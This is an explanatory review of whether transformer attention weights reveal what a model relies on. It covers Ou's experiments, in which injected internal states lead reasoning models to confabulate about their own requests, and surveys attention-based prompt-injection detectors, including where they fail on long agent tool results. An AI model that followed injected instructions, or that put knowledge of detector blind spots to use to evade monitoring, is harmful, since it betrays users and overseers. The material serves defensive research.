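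Their second test changed the weights but kept the word vectors fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 in the classification tasks. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few words provided most of the evidence and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

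Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained part of the model that computes the weights and picked new ones separately for each text, which does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although the attention could not move as far from the original as in the text-by-text search.

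They also tested whether the weights contained useful information by training a simpler network that processed each word independently of its neighbours and averaged its word vectors using fixed weights from another model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Original model | Original design with equal weights | Simple network with original weights | Simple network with imitator's weights |
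|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights helped the simple network far more than the imitator's weights did, so the original weights contain information about which words are useful. This does not settle whether the models relied on those words, because some of the models barely needed attention to do their task, as the column for equal weights shows. On two further tasks, which involved sorting news texts by topic, equal weights lowered the score by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks as unsuitable for the debate. In a fourth test, they retrained the original design from eight random starting points to see how much attention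 varies by chance. It varied greatly on some texts, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less surprising.

The two papers are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a heatmap does not identify the one set of words that produced a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that this should worry anyone who wants a faithful account of the model's computation, but argued that the weights are not arbitrary and can still give a plausible account. However, a word can be useful for a task without the model relying on it.

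*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), by Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith, came closer to measuring reliance. Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero, and the prediction often stayed the same, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022). The highest weight did tend to matter more than a lower one, but they often had to remove many words before the decision changed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) supports the view that weights carry information, since it found that they stay closely related to the words' internal vectors even after adversarial changes. But this finding concerns the vectors that go into the average, not the effect on the answer.

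Results from language models mostly support the sceptics. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that told a model not to use a certain word. At the point where the model either used or avoided the word, "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 either way, and the forbidden word received 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. These weights are averaged over all heads and layers, so they could hide differences in a few heads. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several inserted texts and found that the one that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 36 matched cases and measured attention in a single layer.

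### Why weight and reliance come apart

One reason is that value vectors differ in size. Before a head's output joins the token's vector, the model multiplies each value by an output matrix. The length, or norm, of this transformed value determines how much a given attention weight can add. Suppose a head divides its attention among an attention sink, the user's instruction and an injected phrase, each simplified to one token.

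| Token | Attention weight | Norm of transformed value | Weight × norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Injected phrase | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |

Ranking by vector length reverses the ranking by attention weight. The injected phrase has the smallest weight but adds the longest vector, while the sink gets 70 per cent of the attention and adds almost nothing.

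Another reason is that earlier layers mix information between tokens, so a head can collect an instruction from, say, the full stop after it. Jain and Wallace suspected something similar in their recurrent networks, where each word's vector could include information from every other word. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, τ between attention and the gradient on film reviews rose from 0.37 to 0.65. It can also be a mistake to read a low weight as a sign that the model ignores a token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a trigger phrase changes the language of the output, and found that access to the trigger's tokens mattered mainly in layers 0 and 17. The later layers use information that has already moved from those tokens to others.

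Later components can also cancel what a head adds. If one head adds a vector u to a token's vector and a later layer adds −0.9u, only a tenth of the first head's effect remains. The first head's weights and norms would not show this cancellation. The small model of Yüksel and colleagues contained heads that similarly cancelled each other's errors within one layer.

### Norm-weighted attention

The last column of the table above is norm-weighted attention, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed as a replacement for raw weights. For a token with vector x and weight α, the measure is

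‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (xWⱽ + bⱽ)Wᴼ

Here Wⱽ and bⱽ produce the value, and Wᴼ is the head's part of the output matrix. Anyone with access to the model's parameters can calculate this expression from a single run.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied it to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large weights to [SEP], a token that marks the end of a passage. The norm-weighted figures for [SEP] were small, because heads that gave it more weight tended to give it a shorter transformed value (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also gave common words shorter transformed values but not lower weights, so the weights alone did not show how little those words added.

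A norm has no direction, so it cannot show whether two tokens' contributions reinforce or cancel each other. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include direction by measuring how much of each token's contribution points the same way as the total output:

c = α · (‖f(x)‖ / ‖o‖) · cos θ

The vector o is the output, and θ is the angle between it and f(x). The contribution weights add up to 1, and a token whose vector points against the output has a negative weight. In the example, suppose the instruction adds (0.40, 0), the injected phrase adds (0.30, 0.40) and the sink adds (−0.07, 0). The output is then (0.63, 0.40), and the contribution weights are 0.45, 0.63 and −0.08.

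Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the transformed values of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much the model's predictions got worse. They did not remove attention sinks, because doing so causes disproportionate damage. If a measure is good, removing its highest-ranked tokens should hurt predictions more than removing its lowest-ranked ones. Raw attention did worst, multiplying it by the norm did better, and also accounting for direction did best.

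A token's contribution can have a small norm and still matter. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's value vector is short but tends to point away from the value vectors of other tokens. When Cunningham and Cirone gradually reduced it to zero, the model's predictions steadily got worse. All of these measures also stop at the output of a head or layer, so they cannot show what the rest of the model does with that output.

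### Attention rollout

Rollout tries to follow information across layers. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced it along with a related method called attention flow. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix over the heads and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the vector that each token carries forward:

Â = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices together, layer by layer. Suppose a prompt consists of an instruction token, a full stop and a last token. In layer 1, the full stop gives 0.8 of its attention to the instruction, and the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.1 to the instruction, 0.8 to the full stop and 0.1 to itself. Rollout assigns the instruction a score of 0.21, made up of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 directly and (0.5 × 0.8) × (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.16 through the full stop. The layer 2 weights alone don't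 show the instruction's influence through the full stop, which makes up most of the score.

But rollout has the same faults as raw weights, because it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Its shares are never negative, so it cannot represent contributions that cancel out. The fixed half-and-half mixture is a convention, and the real balance differs between tokens and layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that its "information flow" is a property of the rollout matrices, not the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors. Rollout also ignores which answer the model gives, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. If a prompt contains two conflicting instructions, rollout gives one set of shares without showing which instruction each share supports.

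In chat models, the causal mask also gives early tokens more indirect influence, so rollout would assign a large share of the credit to the first token whatever it contained. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a text-generating model, using questions about passages where the answer's location was known. Rollout's average precision in finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that altered attention and measured the effect on the output.

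Attention flow treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the largest possible flow from a prompt token to a later one. The number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers and the fourth power of the number of tokens. For 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, attention flow takes on the order of 10¹⁵ operations, compared with about 30 million for rollout.

### Deleting text from the prompt

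The most direct way to test whether a model relies on some text is to delete it and see whether the output changes. In the gardening-club example, a researcher removes "Please answer in French" from the minutes and checks whether the summary is then in English. This works on any model, even if the researcher can't see its internal states.

Deleting the line also changes the prompt's length, so it is safer to replace it with harmless text of the same length, though the result then depends partly on the replacement. The model may have used a passage even if deleting it changes nothing. If the user had also asked for French, for example, removing either request alone might have no effect. Testing combinations of passages solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 passages already have more than a million. *AtMan* reports that two popular methods that repeatedly alter the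 input take several hundred thousand runs of the model.

Even a clean result shows only that the text mattered, and not which heads or layers carried its information to the answer.

### Attention knockout

Knockout leaves the text in place and blocks chosen connections between tokens. The researcher sets the attention score from one token to another to minus infinity before softmax, as the causal mask does. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this to trace how a model completes a factual statement. Blocking the last token's attention to different words, a few layers at a time, showed that information from the rest of the statement reached it in earlier layers than information from the subject's name did.

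When a token is blocked, softmax redistributes its weight to the other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) points out. In the three-token example, blocking the injected phrase raises the instruction's weight only from 0.20 to 0.22, which is harmless. Blocking the sink raises the instruction's weight to 0.67 and the injected phrase's to 0.33, so their contributions rise from 0.40 and 0.50 to 1.33 and 1.67. The output could change drastically, and a careless reader would conclude that the model relied on what the sink contained. Setting the token's value to zero while keeping its weight, as Cunningham and Cirone did, avoids the redistribution.

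Information can also bypass a blocked connection. If a researcher stops the last token from attending to an instruction only in layer 15, the same information may still reach it in layer 16, or through another token that already has it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) therefore blocked connections in several layers at once. But blocking more connections is closer to deleting the instruction, so it shows less about which route the information takes.

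Knockout experiments need controls because any interference with a model can damage it. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* tested whether certain heads link a cultural identity to an associated item. It blocked that link, then blocked the link to a different identity as a comparison, and repeated the knockout 100 times to build a random baseline. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) used ten kinds of block to study how a model chooses among labelled options. It applied each block to every head in either four consecutive layers or all layers. Blocking an option's marker from its name, its description or the other options shows which of these connections the choice depends on.

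The choice of score can also mislead. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked whole regions of a prompt, such as the system instructions or the worked examples, and reported the percentage change in the average log probability of the correct answer. This measure exaggerates effects in confident models, as the paper notes. A drop from −0.1 to −0.2 counts as 100 per cent, while an equal drop from −1.0 to −1.1 counts as only 10 per cent.

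### Activation patching

Activation patching tests an internal state by replacing it with one from another run. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The researcher takes a prompt that the model answers correctly and a minimally edited version with a different answer. They record one component's output on the edited prompt, such as the output of head 7 in layer 15, then run the original prompt with the recorded output substituted for that component's own. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct token minus its score for the alternative, before conversion to probabilities.

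Suppose this difference is 4 on the original prompt and −2 on the edited one, and patching one head brings it down to 1. The patch has then moved the output halfway from one answer to the other. Path patching is more specific because it replaces only what one head sends to another, so it can show, for instance, that an early head affects the answer through a particular later head.

Tan and colleagues use these tools to decide which heads matter for retrieving information from long texts. They kept full attention in the selected heads and used a type that needs less computation in the rest. With seven of these other heads for every full-attention head, the model matched the overall performance of a layer-by-layer design with a three-to-one ratio. This is some practical evidence that the method picks out important heads.

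Tan and colleagues treat a component as dispensable if patching it changes almost nothing. That conclusion is safe only for one component at a time, because if two heads carry the same information, patching either may have no effect while patching both changes the answer. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. Changing "French" to "Dutch" finds components that carry the choice of language but misses those that detect a request, because both prompts contain one. The tokens in the two prompts must also line up by position, and the patched run can contain a combination of states that would never occur in a normal run.

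A head's output may change because the head attended to different tokens or because the same tokens had different values. Patching the output also does not distinguish between these two causes.

### Replaying or freezing attention patterns

To separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values, a researcher can freeze the weights, or reuse the weights from one run in another, and let the values change as usual. The 2019 papers contain simple versions of this. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights while keeping the word vectors fixed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed one model's weights on another network.

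Suppose a comparison prompt replaces the injected phrase with harmless text. The harmless text has a weight of 0.04 and a transformed value with norm 1, so it contributes 0.04. The injected phrase had a weight of 0.10 and a norm of 5, so it contributed 0.50, which is 0.46 more. Combining the harmless text's weight with the injected phrase's value gives 0.04 × 5 = 0.20. The change in attention would then account for 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 of the 0.46 difference.

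If the researcher keeps the new weight and swaps in the harmless value, however, the result is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. Now the value accounts for 0.40 of the change and attention for only 0.06. Both calculations are correct, because the weight and value are multiplied together and the change has no unique split between them. In a full model, replayed weights are also applied to vectors they were not computed for, and the mismatch may affect later layers. Replay can still show that the shift in attention was not necessary, if the model follows the injected instruction even with the harmless run's weights in every layer.

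### A conflict inside the model

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, presents a hard case for interpreting attention maps. Ou, an independent researcher, changed models' internal states without changing the prompt's text. He recorded the vectors at the end of a prompt such as "Write a haiku about a quark", averaged them, and removed a component shared across prompts. While the model processed another prompt, such as one for a haiku about a cellphone, he added the remainder to the vectors at the end of that prompt in a range of layers. The model then generated its answer without further interference.

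Ou tested six reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models gave the injected topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. For the four models whose final haikus he could score, the haiku was about the injected topic in 95 of 96 runs.

For the attention test, he named the true topic earlier in the prompt and confined the change to neutral text at the end. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the last positions gave the true topic's token 2.0 to 3.4 times as much attention as in a normal run. Attention to the neutral instruction tokens fell, so the increase was not general. Someone who saw only the attention map might have concluded that the model was focusing on the right request.

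Ou then used knockout on this model and a 14-billion-parameter one. In normal runs, stopping every position from attending to the true topic pushed every haiku off topic. Blocking attention to other tokens that received the same total attention did not, so the effect was specific to the true topic. With the injected state present, every haiku was still about the injected topic after the knockout.

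Ou calls the extra attention causally inert. His experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the injected answer does not depend on that attention. The haikus were already about the wrong topic before the knockout, so blocking attention to the true topic could hardly make them worse. That attention might have raised the probability of the true topic, but not enough to change what the haiku was about. Ou describes a competition between the two topics, and with warnings in the prompt, some haikus mentioned both. For the knockout, he scored only the topic of the finished haiku, so he would have missed a small shift in probability.

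Conversely, the normal runs show that small attention weights can matter. The last few positions supplied only about 6 to 8 per cent of the attention the true topic received. Blocking only that attention made 92 per cent of haikus go off topic in the smaller model, but 25 per cent in the larger one. The larger model seems to collect the topic at earlier positions as well, although Ou notes that it may instead compensate for the block.

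A second experiment shows that content can change while attention stays about the same. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name. When Ou injected the state from a prompt with "Alice" in place of "Mary", these heads attended to "Mary" at 100 to 120 per cent of their normal level, but their output favoured "Alice". Norm-weighted attention could miss this too, because a vector can change direction without changing length.

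These results do not transfer directly to injected instructions in a web page. Ou's method requires access to the model's internal states and puts the new content straight into the last positions, whereas text in a document can reach them only through attention. He also tried writing the request for the wrong topic in the prompt, followed by a warning that gave the right one. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the warning in 6 of 8 cases. When the wrong topic came from the injected state and the warning was the same, models wrote a haiku about only the right topic in about 3 per cent of runs across four models.

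## How does attention shift when untrusted text contains an instruction?

In short prompts, an injected instruction can sharply reduce the attention that certain heads give to the original instruction. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect, and their detector, Attention Tracker, uses it to flag possible injections. The detector worked almost perfectly in their own tests but did much worse when other researchers tried it on the long tool results that agents read.

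### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues summed each head's attention from the last prompt token to the original instruction, then compared the totals for clean and attacked prompts. They used Llama 3 8B and Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark of simple tasks such as spam detection and grammar correction. In some heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, the total was much lower for attacked prompts. Maps of the weights on individual tokens showed that attention had moved to the injected instruction.

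They also compared several kinds of attack. The simplest adds only an instruction to the data, while others first add text meant to make the model drop its earlier task. Attention on the original instruction, summed over all heads, was lower for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

Since only some heads show the effect clearly, a detector has to find them first. Hung and colleagues did this with a small artificial dataset. The instruction was "Say" followed by a random word, and the data were 30 random sentences that GPT-4 had written. For the attacked versions, they appended a line telling the model to ignore its instruction and say something else. They keep a head if

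μN − kσN − (μA + kσA) > 0

Here μN and σN are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the instruction in clean prompts, and μA and σA are the corresponding values for attacked prompts. The number k, normally 4, sets how clearly the two groups must differ.

Suppose a head's attention has a mean of 0.60 and a deviation of 0.03 on clean prompts, and a mean of 0.20 and a deviation of 0.04 on attacked ones. The formula gives 0.60 − 0.12 − (0.20 + 0.16) = 0.12, so the head is kept. If the deviation on clean prompts were 0.08 instead, the result would be −0.08, and the head would be excluded even though its mean attention falls by the same amount.

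The focus score of a new prompt is the average attention that the selected heads give to the original instruction. Attention Tracker flags the prompt if the score is below a threshold. The model calculates the attention weights anyway, so Attention Tracker does not need a second run.

### How well the focus score separates prompts

Hung and colleagues measure performance with AUROC, the area under a curve that plots detected attacks against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean prompt. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. Suppose two clean prompts have focus scores of 0.60 and 0.50, and two attacks have 0.55 and 0.20. The attack has the lower focus score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

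They tested five models on Open-Prompt-Injection and on a dataset from the company deepset:

| Model | Parameters | AUROC, Open-Prompt-Injection | AUROC, deepset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.5 billion | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3 billion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Two detectors that rely only on the text were less consistent. Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second, while a detector from Protect AI scored 0.69 and 0.90.

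The results depended heavily on which heads were chosen. The next table shows how the result for Llama 3 8B on the deepset data changes with k.

| k | Heads used, out of 1,024 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | all | 0.821 |
| 1 | about 440 | 0.825 |
| 2 | about 110 | 0.906 |
| 3 | about 20 | 0.985 |
| 4 | about 3 | 0.986 |
| 5 | about 1 | 0.869 |

The best result uses about three heads, or 0.3 per cent of the model's total. Averaging over all heads weakens the signal because many of them hardly respond, while setting k = 5 leaves only about one head. The heads found with the artificial "Say" prompts also worked on the deepset data, which suggests that they respond to something many short attacks have in common.

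### What a falling share can mean

Any added text can lower the original instruction's share of attention, so a drop in that share does not show that the heads are scoring the instruction lower. Suppose the exponentiated scores in softmax add up to 20 for the instruction and 20 for the data, which gives the instruction a share of 0.50. Adding text whose exponentiated scores total 40 halves that share to 20/80, or 0.25, although the instruction's own scores have not changed.

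The same arithmetic shows when length alone is a poor explanation. Suppose a prompt has 40 data tokens with an exponentiated score of 1 each, and the instruction's exponentiated scores total 60, giving it a 0.60 share of attention. Ten more ordinary tokens would lower that share only to 0.55. To lower it to 0.20, as in the head above, ten injected tokens would need exponentiated scores averaging 20, which means their scores before exponentiation would be about 3 higher than those of ordinary data tokens. Alternatively, the instruction's own scores could have fallen, which would produce the same focus score.

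Hung and colleagues tested the effect of length in Llama 3 by keeping the instruction fixed and varying the length of the data, with and without an attack. The focus score fell as the data got longer, but very slowly compared with the increase in length, so added length is unlikely to explain most of the distraction effect in this model at the lengths they tested. Any conspicuous sentence might have a similar effect to an attack, however, and the comparison did not include a harmless request of the same length in the same place to test this.

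Another of their tests casts doubt on whether the two instructions compete for attention. The deepset data come without an original instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied one, and in Qwen2 they tried 14 different texts in its place. A string of random letters and "today is tuesday", neither of which is an instruction, both gave an AUROC of 0.97. Attention to that part of the prompt evidently falls even when it contains no instruction. The selected heads may attend by default to the place where instructions usually appear, and shift when the data contain something that looks like a request.

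The evidence that the distraction effect makes models follow injected instructions is correlational. Hung and colleagues did not run a causal test, such as knockout, that changes attention weights to see whether the answer changes. Their comparison between kinds of attack is also weak evidence, because the kinds differ in wording and length as well as in success. The combined attack, for example, contains the extra text of three others. A better test would use the same attack text throughout and compare the cases where the model followed it with those where it did not.

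### Long tool results

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on the same five models with data closer to what agents read. They first found that Attention Tracker's public code differs from its published formula. The code divides attention to the instruction by the combined attention to the instruction and data, which leaves out role tags and any attention sink outside these two parts. If a sink takes 0.80 of a head's attention, the instruction 0.12 and the data 0.08, the published formula gives 0.12 and the code gives 0.60.

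The code also mistakenly added a second beginning-of-sequence token for most of the models. This shifted every later token by one place, so the code summed the weights of a slightly wrong set of tokens. After correcting this, Kawasaki and Lee still got an average AUROC of 0.97 on deepset, although Llama 3 scored 0.92 instead of 0.99.

They then used three datasets of attacks on agents and email assistants. LLMail-Inject consists of attack emails from a competition, and they paired 272 of these with versions from which a language model had removed the injected text. From InjecAgent, which simulates agents with tools, they used 992 attacks but only 16 clean examples. AgentDojo puts injected instructions inside structured tool results from simulated workplaces and banks. They used only 51 samples from it, because the larger set needed too much memory. (Their method stores every head's full attention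 map, which raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens.)

The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. AttnDA is a detector that Kawasaki and Lee built from the same attention measurements. "Artificial" means they selected or weighted the heads using the original "Say" prompts, and "same" means they used other examples from the dataset in question.

| Dataset | Attention Tracker, artificial | Attention Tracker, same | AttnDA, artificial | AttnDA, same |
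|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than chance. In Llama 3, the focus scores of clean and attacked prompts largely overlapped. The AgentDojo prompts were much longer than the deepset ones, and dilution of attention may partly explain the poor detection. But tool results also differ from plain sentences in structure and content, and the experiment did not vary length, structure and content separately. The result limits how far one can extend the length check by Hung and colleagues, but it does not contradict that check for short prompts.

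AttnDA shows another reason for the failure. It gives every head its own weight instead of keeping a few heads and treating them equally. Apart from a small stabilising term, the weight is the head's mean in attacked prompts minus its mean in clean ones, divided by the sum of the two variances (the squared standard deviations). The head in the earlier example falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and gets a weight of −0.40/0.0025 = −160. A head that rises from 0.30 to 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in both groups, gets 0.06/0.0018, or about +33. Attention Tracker would discard this second head because it keeps only heads whose values fall.

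Heads of this second kind were common in the AgentDojo data. In Qwen2, 42 per cent of heads gave the user's instruction a larger share of attention when an attack was present. On deepset and LLMail-Inject, such heads had almost no weight in the detector. An injected instruction in a tool result therefore seems to change attention differently from one in a short text. A fall in attention to the user's instruction is not a universal sign of an attack.

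The small sample makes the details uncertain. When Kawasaki and Lee refitted the detector to random resamples of the data, the direction of the change on AgentDojo was unstable for about a quarter of Qwen2's heads. AttnDA's score of 0.94 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 1.00, which is well above Attention Tracker's 0.62. But when Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on the other three datasets, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.62 to 0.65. They conclude that a detector for agents needs examples from agents in its training data.

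### Helpful and conflicting instructions

A practical detector must also handle harmless instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to improve a text, and its grammar tool returns the advice "use active voice for clarity". This is an instruction in untrusted text, but it helps with the user's task. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, criticise earlier detectors for treating such advice as an attack. Their detector distinguishes three kinds of input: text with an instruction that conflicts with the intended task, text with one that supports it, and text with neither.

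AlignSentinel uses different rows of the attention matrix from Attention Tracker. A tool result comes after the user's request, so its tokens can attend to the request. For each pair of a tool-result token and a request token, AlignSentinel collects the attention weight from every head in every layer. In a model with 1,024 heads, each pair gives 1,024 weights. One version averages these weights over all pairs and passes the averages to a small neural network. The other processes each pair separately before averaging the results, which preserves more detail.

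Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to create 80 agents in eight areas, such as coding and shopping, to train and test the detector. In each area, eight agents supplied the training data and two supplied the test data. The tests covered direct injection, where the user's message conflicts with the system prompt, and indirect injection, where the tool result conflicts with the user's request. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of conflicting inputs that it misses. The ranges show how these rates vary across the eight areas, with Qwen3-8B as the model.

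| Detector and setting | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, direct | 0–2% | 49–95% |
| Attention Tracker, indirect | 1–15% | 1–49% |
| AlignSentinel, direct | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| AlignSentinel, indirect | 0–1% | 0–1% |

(A summary elsewhere in the paper gives slightly higher error rates for indirect injection with the same model, up to 2 per cent false positives and 4 per cent false negatives.)

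Jia and colleagues blame Attention Tracker's errors partly on its single threshold, which is hard to choose for many kinds of input. The direct results fit this criticism, since the detector almost never raised a false alarm but missed most attacks, as it would if the threshold were too low. However, error rates at one threshold cannot show whether a better threshold would have fixed the problem, and AUROC could have helped to show this.

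The direct setting is also a poor match for Attention Tracker, which relies on a drop in attention when a request appears in the data. In this setting, even the inputs that Jia and colleagues label as having no instruction are often requests, such as one for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime. The conflicting version adds a sentence that contradicts one of the system prompt's rules.

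Training explains part of the gap between the two detectors. AlignSentinel was trained on thousands of examples from the same area, while Attention Tracker's heads were selected using the artificial "Say" prompts. When Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel to recognise only two classes, conflicting and harmless, its error rates for indirect injection were still at most 4 per cent, so most of its advantage over Attention Tracker does not depend on the third class.

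AlignSentinel made more errors on some outside data. On rule-following tests from the IHEval benchmark, the averaging version missed 10 to 16 per cent of conflicts, depending on the model. On Open-Prompt-Injection, the same version flagged 15 per cent of harmless inputs with Llama 3.1 8B, and the more detailed version flagged 6 per cent.

It is also uncertain whether the classifier detects conflict itself. Jia and colleagues illustrate the attention patterns with a request for discount coupons for Nike shoes on Amazon. Both harmless tool results mention Nike, Amazon and coupons. The conflicting one contains an instruction to help with a resale scam and mentions neither company, so it has fewer words in common with the request. Heads that match related words would give the request less attention for that reason alone. Other conflicting examples add the new instruction after the genuine tool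 result, which reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. A stricter test would use helpful and conflicting instructions with nearly the same words.

### Finding the injected words

Zhong, Miao and colleagues built Rennervate, a detector that identifies individual injected tokens and deletes them, because a detector that only flags a whole document leaves the application without the information it needed. They describe it in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), published at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference.

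Rennervate lets the model write the beginning of its answer and records the attention from up to 32 answer tokens to each token of the untrusted text. A small network learns which attention heads and answer tokens are most informative and scores each token of the text on whether it looks injected. Rennervate then averages the scores over five neighbouring tokens to remove isolated errors, and flags the text if more than five tokens in a row still look injected.

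The attention weights of several answer tokens contain information that one token's weights do not. With Dolly, a 7-billion-parameter model, Rennervate classified 81 per cent of texts correctly using one answer token, 93 per cent using two and 98 per cent using 32.

Zhong and colleagues built a dataset for training and testing, with 100,000 attacked and 10,000 clean examples from 300 kinds of task. Each injected instruction is a simple question with a known answer, such as what the first month is called. An attack counts as successful if the answer appears in the model's output. On a balanced test set, Rennervate's accuracy was between 97.9 and 99.6 per cent across five models. With Llama 3 8B, it flagged 0.84 per cent of clean texts and missed 0.42 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent and 19.5 per cent for Attention Tracker on the same data.

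Even with its low false positive rate, Rennervate could raise mostly false alarms where attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 web pages contained an injected instruction, Rennervate would flag about 940 pages at these error rates, and only about 100 of those would be real attacks.

Attention can also reveal an injected instruction that the model does not follow. In a sample of 1,000 attacks from the test set, 61 per cent succeeded against Llama 3 without a defence. At that rate, about 1,960 of the 5,000 attacks in the full test set would have failed. Rennervate missed 21 of the 5,000, so it must have detected nearly all of the failed attacks too. The attention pattern it detects therefore depends mainly on whether an injected instruction is present, and is not enough to make the model follow that instruction.

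After Rennervate deleted the tokens it had identified, the attack success rate fell to 0.2 per cent or less in all five models. This confirms that the answers relied on the injected text.

Zhong and colleagues also tested Rennervate on five new task pairs, in which the injected text contained both an instruction and material for the injected task. Accuracy was above 90 per cent in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and task pair. In one of the other two, with Llama 3, the detector missed 35 per cent of attacks, and nearly a quarter of attacks still succeeded after Rennervate had cleaned the text. Attackers who know how a detector works can also weaken it, so error rates on fixed datasets do not show how well it would resist them.

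### A claimed proof about attention graphs

One can also treat attention as a network of tokens, with attention weights as the strengths of the links between them. *Spectral Guardrails* (ICML 2026) claims to prove that every successful injection must cause a collapse in this network's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected it is.

Algebraic connectivity measures how hard it is to split a network into separate parts. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix with each token's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative strengths of the individual links elsewhere. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), a separate paper on mistaken tool calls, describes one way to build such a network, by making the links the same in both directions and combining all the heads in a layer.

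Suppose a network has two instruction tokens and two data tokens, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair. If the four links between the pairs also have strength 1, the connectivity is 4. It falls to 0.4 if those four links weaken to 0.1, and to 0 if they are removed. An injected instruction that drew attention away from the system prompt could weaken such links. But softmax gives every visible token some weight, so the connectivity of a real attention network never reaches zero, and a proof would have to state how large a fall counts as a collapse.

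The general claim also has a simple counterexample. Suppose a model has one head that always spreads its attention evenly, so the last token gives 0.2 to each of five tokens. The instruction's value adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, the injected token's value adds 3 to the score of the attacker's answer, and the other values add nothing. The correct answer gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the attacker's gets 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the injection succeeds. If a harmless token replaces the injected one, the correct answer wins, even though the attention weights and the connectivity are the same.

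A valid proof would need an assumption that excludes this kind of case. One option is to define a successful injection partly by its effect on attention, but then the collapse would be true by definition. Real models can also change their output with little change in attention, as Ou showed with heads that kept attending to "Mary" while their output favoured "Alice".

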